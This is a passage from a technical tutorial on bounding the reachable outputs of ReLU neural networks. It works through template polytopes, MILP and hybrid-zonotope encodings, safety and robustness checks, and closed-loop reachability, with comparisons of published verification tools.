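Three of the six half-spaces are now redundant. For example, (1, 0) is the average of (1, 1) and (1, −1), and averaging their two inequalities gives y₁ ≤ 1/2. In general, a half-space is redundant if some nonnegative combination of the others has the same direction and a bound that is no larger. An LP can check this, and it can also tighten a bound from a solver that stopped early. If the solver had only proved y₁ ≤ 0.6, the two diagonal inequalities would lower the bound to 1/2.

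P is bounded exactly when no nonzero vector v satisfies d·v ≤ 0 for every d in the template. If such a v exists, we can add any positive multiple of it to a point of P and stay in P. The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) fail this test because v = (−1, −1) satisfies all three inequalities. Equivalently, the directions must span the output space, and some combination of them with strictly positive weights must equal zero. With q outputs, this takes at least q + 1 directions.

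In the plane, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) are enough to make P bounded, because they sum to zero. For the running example, they give a triangle with corners (1/2, 1), (1/2, −1/2) and (−1, 1) and area 1.125, more than twice that of the box. A template that contains both directions along every axis always gives a bounded P, so including them is a sensible default.

### Template error and hull error

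We call the points of P outside conv(Y) template error. They remain because the template lacks directions that would exclude them. The points of conv(Y) that are not in Y are hull error, and no half-space can remove them without also cutting off reachable outputs. In the running example, the two diagonal directions remove all of the template error, which has an area of 0.25. The remaining area of 0.25 is hull error. Since Y is a path with no area, almost every point of the final triangle is unreachable.

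Template error can also be measured as a distance. Because P contains conv(Y), the Hausdorff distance between them is the distance to conv(Y) from the point of P farthest away from it. Writing ρ_P for the support function of P, this distance equals

max { ρ_P(u) − ρ(u) : u has length 1 }.

To see why, let p be the point of P farthest from conv(Y), c the point of conv(Y) nearest to p, and δ > 0 the distance between them. Let u be the unit vector that points from c to p. Since c is the nearest point, no part of conv(Y) extends further than c in direction u, so ρ(u) = u·c. But u·p = u·c + δ, so the support function of P exceeds ρ by at least δ in direction u. The difference cannot exceed δ in any direction, since a point of P that extends further than conv(Y) by some amount is at least that far from conv(Y).

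In the running example, the points of the box farthest from the triangle are the corners (1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1), both at distance √2/4, or about 0.354. The point (0, 1/2), which belongs to every enclosure, is also √2/4 from Y, the set of reachable outputs. The two extra directions therefore halve the area of P but do not reduce the largest distance from a point of P to Y.

### How many directions a given accuracy requires

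The convex hull of a ReLU network's outputs is a polytope, so a finite template, the outward normals of its faces, reproduces it exactly. But we do not know these normals in advance, and there may be an enormous number of them. A ball is a useful test case because a network can approximate a round set.

Suppose we enclose a ball of radius 1 and want no point of P to lie more than ε outside it. A half-space that touches the ball at d excludes the point (1 + ε)u only if the angle between u and d is less than arccos(1/(1 + ε)), which is roughly √(2ε) for small ε. Each direction therefore takes care of a small cap on the sphere, and the caps together have to cover it. In q dimensions the sphere has q − 1 dimensions, so the number of caps grows in proportion to

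(1/ε)^((q − 1)/2).

With two outputs, eight directions are enough for an error of 0.1, and 23 for an error of 0.01. Making the error ten times smaller multiplies the number of directions by about 3 with two outputs, about 32 with four and about 316 with six. With more than a handful of outputs, a uniformly accurate enclosure takes too many directions to be practical, so the template has to consist mainly of directions relevant to the question being studied.

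### Boxes, octagons and tilted boxes

The usual starting point is the axis-aligned box, which uses 2q directions for q outputs and gives the exact range of each output, but cannot express any relation between outputs.

An octagon template adds the sums and differences of every pair of outputs, with directions such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the plane, for a total of 2q² directions. It reproduces the hull in the running example, but only because the triangle's sloping sides happen to run at 45 degrees. If we double the first output, for instance by changing its unit, the triangle has area 0.5 and the octagon has area 0.75. The box's area doubles along with the triangle's, to 1, so only the octagon's fit depends on how the outputs are scaled.

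Another option is to tilt the box. We run the network on random inputs and compute the principal components of the outputs, which are perpendicular axes ordered by how much the outputs vary along them. We then use both directions along each axis. If the outputs form the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), for example, the axis-aligned box has area 1 and the tilted box has area 0. An unrepresentative sample can make P looser, but P still contains every output because the bounds come from the solver.

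In the running example, tilting the box to match the principal components makes it larger. If x is uniformly distributed over [−1, 1], half of the sampled outputs are (0, 0), which turns the main axis about 19 degrees from the vertical and gives a box of area 0.60. This happens because principal components depend on which outputs are frequent, not just on the extreme outputs that determine the size of the enclosure.

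| Template | Directions for q outputs | For q = 6 | Area in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest bounded template | q + 1 | 7 | 1.125 |
| Axis-aligned box | 2q | 12 | 0.5 |
| Box along principal components | 2q | 12 | 0.60 |
| Octagon | 2q² | 72 | 0.25 |

### Using the maximisers to choose the next direction

At the input that a solved MILP returns, the network's output is a point on the boundary of the hull. Frehse calls such a point a maximiser. The convex hull of all maximisers found so far, call it I, lies inside conv(Y), so the two polytopes bracket the hull:

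I ⊆ conv(Y) ⊆ P.

Computing I requires no further MILPs. I is an inner estimate of the hull of Y, not of Y itself, because only the maximisers are known to be reachable. If the solver stops early, the output at the incumbent can replace the maximiser as a point of I.

Another direction could help where I and P differ most. For each face of I with outward unit normal n, an LP computes the maximum of n·y over P, and the gap is this maximum minus the value of n·y on the face. The next MILP uses the normal of the face with the largest gap as its direction. If it finds an output beyond the face, I grows. Otherwise, the face is part of the boundary of conv(Y), and P now has a matching face.

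In the running example, the four axis directions give the maximisers (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so I is the whole triangle while P is the box. The triangle's vertical side has difference 0, and its two sloping sides, with normals along (1, 1) and (1, −1), both have difference 0.354. Solving the MILPs for these two directions finds no new outputs and makes P equal to I, so we know after six MILPs that P is exactly the hull. The octagon template would have needed eight, and we would still have had to compare its polytope with I to prove this.

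In general, the distance from I to the farthest corner of P is an upper limit on the template error, so we can stop when that distance is small enough. For a hull with v corners in the plane, about 2v MILPs are enough if every maximiser is a corner, since each solve either finds a new corner or confirms a side. With more outputs, listing the faces of I also becomes computationally demanding.

Frehse developed his maximiser computations for linear dynamical systems, where earlier experiments had used coarser inner estimates. From those experiments he concludes that tight inner estimates can save much of the refinement effort, and he points to Kamenev's method of mutually converging polytopes as an algorithm that uses them. Suitable directions can be found without inner estimates, but this takes a lot of computation.

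### Directions derived from the weights

The network's weights also contain information about the shape of its output set. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) uses the weights to choose the template before solving any optimisation problem.

Suppose the inputs of a layer satisfy c·x ≤ r, and the layer computes y = Wx + b with an invertible matrix W. Then x = W⁻¹(y − b), so the outputs satisfy

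(cW⁻¹)·y ≤ r + cW⁻¹b,

where c is a row vector. The direction c has become cW⁻¹. When W has no inverse, the method uses the pseudoinverse W†, which undoes W as far as possible. There are two cases.

- If the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, many inputs share an output and cW† is only a good guess.
- If it has more outputs than inputs, the outputs lie on a lower-dimensional plane. The method adds both directions along each axis perpendicular to that plane. If W has full rank, the resulting directions are exactly those of the transformed polytope.

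A ReLU never outputs a negative value, so the output set may have a new face at zero. The method therefore adds the negative axis direction for each neuron. Finally, it compares all pairs of directions and discards one from each pair if the cosine of the angle between them is above a threshold. The experiments use a threshold of 0.98, which corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees.

In the running example, the input range has the directions 1 and −1. Ignoring lengths, the hidden layer turns them into (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The two pre-activations always differ by 1/2, so their pairs of values lie on a line, and the method adds (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The ReLUs add (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The output layer turns these six directions into (−1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (1, −1).

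This list includes the normals to both sloping sides of the hull, found without sampling. It lacks the normal to the vertical side, (−1, 0), so P has an extra corner at (−3/4, 3/4) and an area of 0.625. The published algorithm, however, also adds the negative axis directions after the output layer, even though that layer has no ReLU. This supplies (−1, 0), which makes P equal to the hull. It also adds a duplicate of (0, −1), which the last step removes.

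The method keeps only the directions and recomputes the limits r for the whole network. A poor direction can therefore waste time but cannot make P unsound. Entesari and Fazlyab also prove that P stays bounded if every weight matrix has full rank. Because the old polytope is bounded, any unbounded direction v of the new one must satisfy W†v = 0. If the layer has no more outputs than inputs, full rank then forces v = 0. For other layers, the added perpendicular directions rule out any nonzero v. Their proof does not cover the removal of similar directions, so it is worth checking that the final template gives a bounded polytope.

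### The double-integrator and quadrotor experiments

Entesari and Fazlyab tested these templates on two linear systems, a double integrator and a quadrotor model, with ReLU controllers trained to imitate model predictive control. The double integrator has two state variables, position and velocity, and its controller has hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. The quadrotor model has six state variables, and its controller has two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. They followed the quadrotor for 12 steps of 0.1 seconds.

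They compared the method with their own earlier ReachLipBnB and with ReachLP, which uses a looser relaxation and splits the input set either uniformly or with guidance from simulations. Each method used its own template. The table counts one optimisation problem per direction and time step.

| Method | Double integrator: problems | Double integrator: time | Quadrotor: problems | Quadrotor: time |
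|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachLP, guided splitting | 24 | 1.1 s | 144 | 18.8 s |
| ReachLP, uniform splitting | 24 | 6.0 s | – | over 27 hours |
| ReachLipBnB | 24 | 2.5 s | 192 | 2,170 s |
| Adaptive template | 74 | 10.0 s | 426 | 214 s |

On the quadrotor, the adaptive template has about 36 directions per step, three times as many as a box and half as many as an octagon. In the published plots, its enclosures of the double integrator are considerably tighter than the others, especially at later steps. Its enclosures of the quadrotor's first two state variables stay tight through all 12 steps. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the directions, because the methods also differ in how they compute the bounds.

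Entesari and Fazlyab got these times with branch and bound, not a MILP solver. Their method splits the box of starting states and uses linear bounds from DeepPoly. They treat all time steps up to the current one as one deep network, so they always split the original box rather than a general polytope, which is awkward to split and needs LPs to bound. The quadrotor's starting box is also very small, with three of its six sides only 0.0002 long.

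The description of the scheme mistakenly combines the upper bounds of the pieces by taking their minimum. A reimplementation needs their maximum to bound the whole set. If we cut the running example at x = 0, the largest y₂ is 0 on the left piece and 1 on the right. Taking the minimum would give y₂ ≤ 0 and exclude nearly every reachable output.

The choice of directions does not depend on this solver. A MILP solver could use the same template, and would be the natural choice when the input set is wide in many dimensions but few neurons are unstable.

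### A false alarm inside the hull

Suppose the outputs of the running example must avoid the box 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 0.1, 0.4 ≤ y₂ ≤ 0.6. The network's outputs never enter this box, because y₁ is at least 0.4 whenever y₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6. But the box lies inside the triangle conv(Y), so every possible template produces a false alarm.

One way to tighten the enclosure is to split the input set X, enclose the outputs of each piece separately and take the union of the enclosures. The union need not be convex, so it can follow the bend in the output set Y. Its tightness depends on where we split X and on the template.

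| Cuts in the input range | Template | MILPs | Total area | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | octagon | 8 | 0.25 | yes |
| x = 0 | octagon | 16 | 0.25 | yes |
| x = 1/2 | box | 8 | 0.5 | yes |
| x = 1/2 | octagon | 16 | 0 | no |
| x = 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | box | 16 | 0.25 | no |

A cut at x = 0 doesn't tighten the enclosure, because the right piece still contains the whole path. A cut at x = 1/2 separates the two segments. With octagons, each enclosure is then exactly one segment, and the union equals Y. Splitting removes hull error but not the template error of each piece, so with boxes the same cut yields two squares that together fill the original box. The alarm remains until further cuts make the squares smaller.

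Splitting only the pieces that cause an alarm saves much of this work. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) describes a tool that does this. PyRAT analyses a box of inputs and, if the result is inconclusive, cuts the box into equal parts along one input and analyses each part in the same way. It chooses the input by multiplying the width of each input's range by an estimate of how strongly the outputs depend on that input. Like other input splitting, this is practical only for networks with few inputs.

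### Keeping the binaries in the set description

Another solution is to avoid forming the convex hull. The MILP's constraints, including those on its binary variables, already describe Y exactly, so we can use them to represent the set. Hybrid zonotopes are a standard form for this representation.

A zonotope is the set of all points c + g₁ξ₁ + … + gₘξₘ, where c and the gⱼ are fixed vectors and each factor ξⱼ ranges from −1 to 1. Requiring the factors to satisfy linear equations gives a constrained zonotope, which can represent any polytope. A hybrid zonotope also has binary factors, which can only be −1 or 1. Each setting of the binary factors gives one constrained zonotope, possibly empty, and the hybrid zonotope is the union of these sets.

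The bent path Y needs only one binary factor σ:

y₁ = (ξ₁ − ξ₂)/4, y₂ = (2 + ξ₁ + ξ₂)/4, with ξ₂ ≤ σ ≤ ξ₁ and σ ∈ {−1, 1}.

For σ = −1, the constraints force ξ₂ = −1, and varying ξ₁ gives the segment from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2). For σ = 1, they force ξ₁ = 1, and varying ξ₂ gives the segment from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1). Two more factors, ξ₃ and ξ₄, turn the inequalities into the equations ξ₁ − σ = 1 + ξ₃ and σ − ξ₂ = 1 + ξ₄. Checking the two cases now removes the false alarm, because the outputs satisfy y₁ = y₂ for σ = −1 and y₁ = 1 − y₂ for σ = 1, and neither line meets the unsafe box.

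*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) gives a construction for any ReLU network. The construction represents each ReLU's graph with four continuous factors, one binary factor and two equations, and connects the layers with a third equation per neuron. The size of the description therefore grows linearly with the number of neurons. The description covers inputs and outputs together, so a new input set only requires intersecting it with the new constraints on x. As with big-M constants, the range chosen for the pre-activations must be large enough for every input set used.

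Most settings of the binary variables correspond to empty pieces. For a network with 40 neurons that approximates cos x₁ + sin x₂, Ortiz and colleagues found 829 nonempty pieces out of 2⁴⁰ (more than a trillion) possible settings. A double-integrator controller with 12 neurons needs 60 binary variables over five time steps, but only eight settings occur for their set of starting states.

In *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu (2022) instead build the set by splitting it at each unstable neuron. Their algorithm intersects the current set with the half-spaces z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, applies the ReLU to each part and takes the union. Each part carries a copy of all existing factors, so the number of binary variables can reach 2ᴺ − 1 for N neurons, which is 4,095 instead of 12 when N = 12.

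Zhang and Xu claim that letting the binary factors take any value from −1 to 1 gives exactly the convex hull, but this is not true in general. They derive it by replacing unions with hulls one at a time, and intersecting hulls along the way can give a set larger than the hull of the intersection. When the claim does hold, one LP per direction gives ρ(d), though the description may be enormous. It holds for the small description of Y above, where relaxing σ leaves only ξ₂ ≤ ξ₁, which gives the triangle.

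We can see this by passing y₁ and y₂ to another layer with an extra neuron h₃ = ReLU(y₂ − 1/2). Every reachable output satisfies h₃ = (y₂ − y₁)/2, and so does every point of the hull, because the equation is linear. However, the relaxed inactive branch contains every point of the triangle with y₂ ≤ 1/2, including (0, 1/2), where the branch has h₃ = 0 and the hull has h₃ = 1/4. The relaxation is therefore a valid enclosure but not the hull.

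In *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes*, Glunt, Robbins and colleagues (2025) call a description of a set sharp if its relaxation equals the set's convex hull. They show that an earlier formula for unions can lose sharpness, offer one that keeps it, and note that intersections often destroy it. For a test network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, they describe the set of inputs for which the output is at least 0.5. After simplification, the description has 21 continuous factors, five binary factors and 14 equations, but its relaxation covers the entire input domain.

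A general technique from integer programming can fix this by multiplying the constraints by products of the binaries and replacing every product with a new variable. The full version gives the exact hull, with 2,042 continuous factors and 1,792 equations. A partial version with 1,118 factors and 504 equations gives a set whose area is only 3.2% larger than the hull's. The size of the description grows exponentially with the number of binaries. Before simplification there were 20 binaries, for which the formula of Glunt and colleagues gives about 262 million continuous factors. Since computing ρ(d) is NP-hard, no method can produce compact sharp descriptions for all networks in polynomial time unless P = NP.

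Without sharpness, answering any exact question about a hybrid zonotope still requires solving a MILP, whether the question is about the range of an output, containment in a goal set or overlap with an unsafe set. Zhang and Xu's overlap test drops the limits on the continuous factors and computes how large the factors would have to be for the two sets to meet. The sets are disjoint exactly when the result exceeds 1. Lemesle and colleagues, whose tool includes hybrid zonotopes, describe them as a way of passing the difficulty to a MILP solver and report that hybrid zonotopes so far scale only to small networks.

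Building the polytope P requires solving one MILP per direction, but each later question about a convex set requires only an LP. For six outputs and a thousand unsafe regions, an octagon template requires 72 MILPs and a thousand LPs. Only the regions that overlap P then need to be checked against the exact description.

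## Using the bounds for safety checks, robustness and feedback control

A safety requirement divides the outputs into allowed and forbidden ones. If the allowed outputs form a polytope, a few support-function values are enough to determine whether the network meets the requirement. If the forbidden outputs form a polytope, checking the enclosure P is a good first test, but a definite answer may require the full MILP. The same computations apply to a network that controls a machine, where each output affects the next input.

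### Safe and unsafe sets

Suppose every output must lie in a safe polytope S = {y : cᵢ·y ≤ rᵢ for i = 1, …, m}. Then

Y ⊆ S exactly when ρ(cᵢ) ≤ rᵢ for every i.

The facet normals cᵢ are therefore the only directions we need. Hull error does not affect this check, because S is convex and so contains Y exactly when it contains conv(Y).

In the running example, suppose the requirement is y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1.2. A single MILP proves this by computing ρ(1, 1) = 1. A box template takes four MILPs and fails to prove it, because the box includes the corner (1/2, 1), whose coordinates sum to 1.5.

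An unsafe polytope B needs a different test. An LP can check whether P and B have a point in common. If they do not, the network is safe. If they do, the test is inconclusive, because the common points may be unreachable.

One more direction is sometimes enough to show that no output lies in a set B. Let B be the box 0.4 ≤ y₁ ≤ 0.5, 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 0.2, which lies inside the box around Y. Every point of B satisfies y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0.2, but every output satisfies y₁ − y₂ ≤ ρ(1, −1) = 0, so no output is in B. We can look for such a direction using the inner polytope I, the convex hull of the maximisers found so far. If I and B are disjoint, an LP gives a direction that separates them, and solving the MILP for that direction shows whether it also separates Y from B. If I and B overlap, no half-space can separate Y from B.

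In that case, we can use Lomuscio and Maganti's feasibility test by adding the inequalities of B to the MILP as constraints on y. A feasible point is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the network is safe.

The box 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 0.1, 0.4 ≤ y₂ ≤ 0.6 causes a false alarm with every template, but the solver can prove safety with three LPs. The first is the LP relaxation, which still has a feasible point at x = 1/4, h₁ = 1/2 and h₂ = 1/4, so the solver has to branch on a₂, which gives the other two. With a₂ = 0, both outputs equal h₁, which cannot be at most 0.1 and at least 0.4. With a₂ = 1, y₁ = h₁ − 2x + 1, and since h₁ ≥ x, keeping y₁ at or below 0.1 requires x ≥ 0.9. Then y₂ = h₁ is at least 0.9, which is outside the box.

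To find the safety margin, which a yes-or-no answer does not give, we can loosen every inequality of B by the same amount t and minimise t over the network's outputs. In the example the minimum is 0.15, so the outputs stay outside the box even if it grows by nearly 0.15 on every side. This leaves ample room for rounding errors and solver tolerances. If the solver stops early, its dual bound is still a valid lower bound on the minimum t.

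### Classifier robustness as a direction

A classifier computes one score per class and chooses the class with the highest score. To test its robustness around an image of class i, let X contain all images that differ from it by at most ε in each pixel. A rival class j never overtakes class i if

ρ(eⱼ − eᵢ) < 0,

where eⱼ is the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. This direction subtracts the true class's score from the rival's. With ten classes, nine such directions decide whether the classification is the same for every image in X.

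Checking robustness means testing whether every output lies in the safe set defined by yⱼ ≤ yᵢ for each rival class j, where i is the true class (the inequalities are strict if ties count as errors). Bounding each score separately can fail to prove this. For example, if the true class's score ranges from 3 to 5 and a rival's score is always exactly 1 lower, the rival's score ranges from 2 to 4. The two ranges overlap even though the true class always scores higher. Evaluating the support function in the direction eⱼ − eᵢ instead gives the exact maximum of yⱼ − yᵢ, which is −1 here.

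We can also treat the running example as a classifier with scores y₁ and y₂. For x ≥ 1/2, the difference y₁ − y₂ is 1 − 2x. Within a radius of 0.1 around the input 0.7, the maximum difference is −0.2, so class 2 has the higher score throughout. Within a radius of 0.2, the maximum is 0, at x = 1/2, where the scores tie.

ρ(eⱼ − eᵢ) also shows which rival comes closest in score, but not how far the image has to change before that rival wins, because the score difference may change quickly or slowly as the image changes. Finding the smallest such change requires a different objective, which Tjeng and colleagues used.

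### Reading a maximising input

The input x\* that attains ρ(d) produces the network's most extreme output in direction d, and its activation pattern shows which neurons are responsible. The network is affine on the polytope of inputs with the same pattern, so its coefficients there give the contribution of each input coordinate to d·y. Treating a hidden layer as the output layer gives the same information about a neuron in that layer.

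In direction (1, 0), the maximiser in the running example is x = 1/2, the point where the second neuron switches on. y₁ rises with slope 1 before this point and falls with slope −1 after it, so the second neuron stops y₁ from growing further. If the maximiser had been at an end of the input range, a larger range might have allowed a larger output.

The maximiser may not be unique. In direction (1, 1), for example, every x from 1/2 to 1 attains the maximum. The solver returns only one maximiser, and others may look quite different. The maximiser may also be an input that never occurs in practice. Most points in a box of images are meaningless pixel patterns, and the box constraints don't exclude them. To find a realistic extreme, we have to describe realistic inputs with linear constraints, which is feasible when the inputs are a few physical quantities but rarely when they are photographs.

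### A network in a feedback loop

When a network controls a linear system, the state x(t) develops according to

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·f(x(t)).

The network receives the current state and returns a control action. The matrix A describes how the state changes without control, and B describes the effect of the action. For starting states in X₀, the support function of the states after one step is

ρ₁(d) = max { (Aᵀd)·x + (Bᵀd)·f(x) : x ∈ X₀ }.

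The next state of a feedback loop can be bounded with the same MILP by adding a term for the current state to the objective. Both terms should be maximised together. For example, let x(t+1) = x(t) + f(x(t)) with f(x) = −x/2, which a ReLU network computes as ½ReLU(−x) − ½ReLU(x). From the interval [−1, 1], the system moves to [−1/2, 1/2]. If we bound the state x and the action f(x) separately and add the two ranges, we get [−3/2, 3/2]. These looser bounds do not rule out divergence, even though the controller halves the state at every step.

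We can bound the states at later steps in two ways. The step-by-step method encloses the states after one step in a polytope and uses that polytope as the input set for the next step. The unrolled method puts k copies of the network and the dynamics into one MILP, so only the starting states and the final enclosure are explicit sets. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) calls the first method concrete and the second symbolic.

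The step-by-step method keeps each MILP small, but it treats the unreachable points in each enclosure as possible states. Their successors enlarge the next enclosure, so the error builds up with each step, which is known as the wrapping effect.

Replacing the reachable set with a box at every step can greatly overestimate it. Suppose A rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees per step, the control input is zero, and X₀ is the square with corners (±1, ±1). The smallest axis-aligned box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. If each step starts from the previous box, the box after eight steps is 16 times as wide as X₀, although the true set has returned to X₀. If each MILP covers two steps, the error disappears because the combined rotation is 90 degrees, which maps the square onto itself. Rotating the template along with the set would also avoid the error.

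If the controller has s unstable neurons at each step, unrolling it over k steps requires ks binaries, with up to 2ᵏˢ patterns. The step-by-step enclosures are useful here too, because they supply the ranges we use to compute neuron bounds for the later copies of the network.

Some of Sherlock's test networks represent a controller and its system over several time steps. Three of the largest test networks form a series in which each has 765 more neurons and five more layers than the one before, which is consistent with adding one time step each time. On one core, Sherlock's solving time grew by a factor of five to eight with each enlargement.

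### What the hull loses between two stages

The rotation example loses precision through a poor template. Even a perfect template loses precision if the reachable set is not convex. To see this, feed the outputs of the running example into a second stage that computes

w = −y₁ − |y₂ − 1/2|.

Everywhere on the bent path Y, y₁ + |y₂ − 1/2| equals 1/2, so every reachable output gives exactly w = −0.5.

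If the second stage receives conv(Y) instead of Y, its input includes the unreachable point (0, 1/2), where w = 0, so the best bound is w ≤ 0. If safety requires w ≤ −0.25, the step-by-step method cannot prove safety without splitting the input set.

The joint MILP contains the constraints of both stages. The absolute value adds two ReLUs, but both have a negative weight in the objective, so they need no binaries. Branching on a₂ is enough to solve the problem:

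| Subproblem | Bound on w |
|---|---|
| root relaxation | 0.25 |
| a₂ = 0, so h₂ = 0 | −0.5 |
| a₂ = 1, so h₂ = x − 1/2 and x ≥ 1/2 | −0.5 |

Solving the joint MILP proves w ≤ −0.5, but its root relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.25, which is looser than the hull's bound of 0. If the solver stops early, the unrolled program can therefore give a looser bound than the step-by-step method. Adding the inequalities of the intermediate enclosure to the joint program helps. Here, adding y₁ ≥ 0 lowers the root bound to at most 0.

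### Nonlinear dynamics

Most machines are nonlinear. A pendulum's motion depends on the sine of its angle, and a car's position changes by its speed times the cosine of its heading. These functions have no exact MILP encoding, so OVERT, a method by Sidrane and colleagues, bounds them above and below with piecewise-linear functions.

OVERT first breaks the dynamics into simple operations by introducing extra variables. For instance, sin(x² + y) becomes v₁ = x², v₂ = v₁ + y and v₃ = sin(v₂). It rewrites products as exponentials of sums of logarithms, after shifting the variables to make them positive. The only nonlinear functions left are then functions of a single variable. Where such a function is convex, chords bound it from above and tangents bound it from below. Where it is concave, the reverse holds. OVERT places the breakpoints to minimise the area between the bounds and the curve, then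 encodes the bounds with binary variables.

These bounds are valid only on a limited range, so OVERT needs a range for the state at each step, which it gets from one-step boxes. At chosen times it also solves an unrolled MILP, whose tighter box becomes the starting set for the steps that follow. OVERT builds each box from the solver's dual bounds on two MILPs per state variable.

Alternatively, OVERT can add the unsafe set to the unrolled MILP and search for a feasible point. The MILP encloses the dynamics rather than representing them exactly, so a feasible point may be a false alarm. Simulating the real system from the same starting state shows whether it is.

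Sidrane and colleagues compared both versions with NNV, which tracks reachable sets, and dReal, a general solver for nonlinear constraints. The pendulum's controller has two layers of 25 neurons and must keep the angle above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps. The second system, TORA, is a cart attached to a spring and moved by a rotating weight. Its controller has three layers of 25 neurons and must keep the cart near the origin for 15 steps. The time limit was 12 hours.

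| Method | Pendulum | TORA |
|---|---|---|
| OVERT, reachable sets | proved in 99 s | proved in 232 s |
| OVERT, unsafe set in the MILP | proved in 77 s | proved in 79 s |
| NNV | not proved, 483 s | timeout |
| dReal | timeout | proved in 12,655 s |

By the eighth step of TORA, NNV was tracking nearly two million polytopes. The comparison is not entirely fair, because NNV was then designed for continuous-time systems and Sidrane and colleagues had to add discrete-time support.

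One-step boxes alone were too loose to prove the pendulum property. For a controller with two layers of 50 neurons, computing them took under 4 minutes. Adding unrolled MILPs at steps 10, 20 and 25 was enough to prove the property and raised the time to just under 12 minutes.

Computing sets can take much longer than answering one question directly. For TORA with three layers of 100 neurons, computing the sets took over 18 hours, while the direct check took less than 9 minutes. But the sets can then be used to answer further questions with little extra work. In the car problem, none of the sets for the ten time steps intersected the goal region, which proved that the car never reaches its goal in that time.

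The bounds on the dynamics add binary variables, but in these experiments solving time depended much more on the binary variables from the controller. Sidrane and colleagues could therefore use enough line segments to keep the relative error of each bound below 2%.

### Mixing short and long steps

OVERT users have to decide when to solve an unrolled MILP and how many steps it should cover. *TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) automates this choice with a two-phase algorithm that takes a time budget as input.

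In the search phase, it solves unrolled programs from the original starting set, covering first one step, then two, then three, and so on. After each program, it updates its estimate of the solving time per step. It continues while this estimate multiplied by the total number of steps is less than the remaining time budget. With ten steps in total and 100 seconds left, for example, it stops searching once the estimate reaches 10 seconds per step.

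The algorithm then covers the remaining steps in jumps of similar length. If the search ends at step 4 of 10, the algorithm makes two jumps of three steps rather than one of four and one of two, because a short final jump could give a loose final set. Starting with the search phase also keeps the early sets tight, which leaves less error to grow later.

The table shows results for a car with a single-layer controller over ten steps. The error is the total volume of the computed boxes divided by the total volume of the smallest boxes around a million simulated states, so 1 is ideal. Because the simulation can miss extreme states, the true error may be somewhat smaller.

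| Method | 100 neurons: error | 100 neurons: time | 200 neurons: error | 200 neurons: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 37.7 | 10.3 s | 37.9 | 11.1 s |
| Hand-chosen steps | 4.90 | 400 s | 5.29 | 378 s |
| TTT | 3.89 | 117 s | 4.43 | 131 s |

On the pendulum and TORA, the algorithm saved less time (21% and 24%) for similar error. The algorithm estimates solving time as growing linearly with the number of steps, but it can grow exponentially, so the algorithm can exceed its budget. A larger budget does not guarantee tighter sets.

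### Faster and looser bounds

When the dynamics are linear, we can avoid the MILP. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) introduced Reach-LP, which uses the linear bounds from CROWN to enclose the controller between two affine functions of the state x. For each direction d, Reach-LP selects the lower or upper function for each control input according to the sign of that input's coefficient in Bᵀd. This gives an upper bound on the next state's extent in direction d that is affine in x, and one LP maximises this bound over the current set.

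Suppose we know only that the controller f(x) = −x/2 from the earlier example lies between −x/2 − 0.1 and −x/2 + 0.1. The next state x + f(x) then lies between x/2 − 0.1 and x/2 + 0.1, so starting from the interval [−1, 1] gives the range [−0.6, 0.6]. This is slightly wider than the true range of [−0.5, 0.5] but much tighter than [−1.5, 1.5], because the bounds preserve the relation between state and action.

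Everett and colleagues compared Reach-LP with Reach-SDP, which uses semidefinite programs. These are convex optimisation problems that are slower to solve than LPs. The test system was again a double integrator, and the controller had two layers of five neurons. They ran both methods with and without splitting the starting set into 16 parts. The error is the area of the enclosure divided by the area of the smallest box around the simulated states, minus 1.

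| Method | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Reach-LP | 0.63 s | 848 |
| Reach-SDP | 20.31 s | 206 |
| Reach-LP with splitting | 9.87 s | 19.87 |
| Reach-SDP with splitting | 347.14 s | 19.35 |

Without splitting, Reach-LP was fast, but its bounds were too loose to prove the safety property that the other three methods proved in the test. When both methods used splitting, Reach-LP was about 35 times faster than Reach-SDP and almost as accurate. Reach-LP also handled deep networks well, taking under 0.75 seconds for a ten-layer controller, while Reach-SDP took over 800 seconds.

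This comparison did not include a MILP, so it does not show how much looser Reach-LP's bounds are than exact ones. The example has only two state variables, which makes splitting unusually effective. A reasonable approach is to try Reach-LP first and use MILPs for the steps or directions where its bounds are too loose.

### A combinatorial method against CORA

For nonlinear systems, the main alternative to MILPs is to propagate sets with a compact description. CORA, a well-established tool, uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved boundaries. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) compared CORA with OVERTVerify, the software that implements OVERT, and with the paper's own MILP method, OvertPoly.

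OvertPoly encloses functions of several variables directly. It places a grid over the current set and computes a lower and an upper value at each grid point. It divides each grid cell into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions, and interpolates the values linearly on each. In the basic encoding, one binary variable per simplex selects the simplex that contains the state. To bound the product of the car's speed and a cosine, OvertPoly bounds the two factors on the grid and combines the bounds, whereas OVERT introduces logarithms and exponentials.

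The benchmarks below include an adaptive cruise control system with six state variables and a car with four. The car's controller has one layer of 500 neurons, and TORA's has three layers of 100 each. The volume is that of the final reachable set.

| Benchmark | OvertPoly: time | OvertPoly: volume | OVERTVerify: time | OVERTVerify: volume | CORA: time | CORA: volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
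| Pendulum | 1.1 s | 0.0527 | 0.7 s | 0.0524 | 0.7 s | 1.84 |
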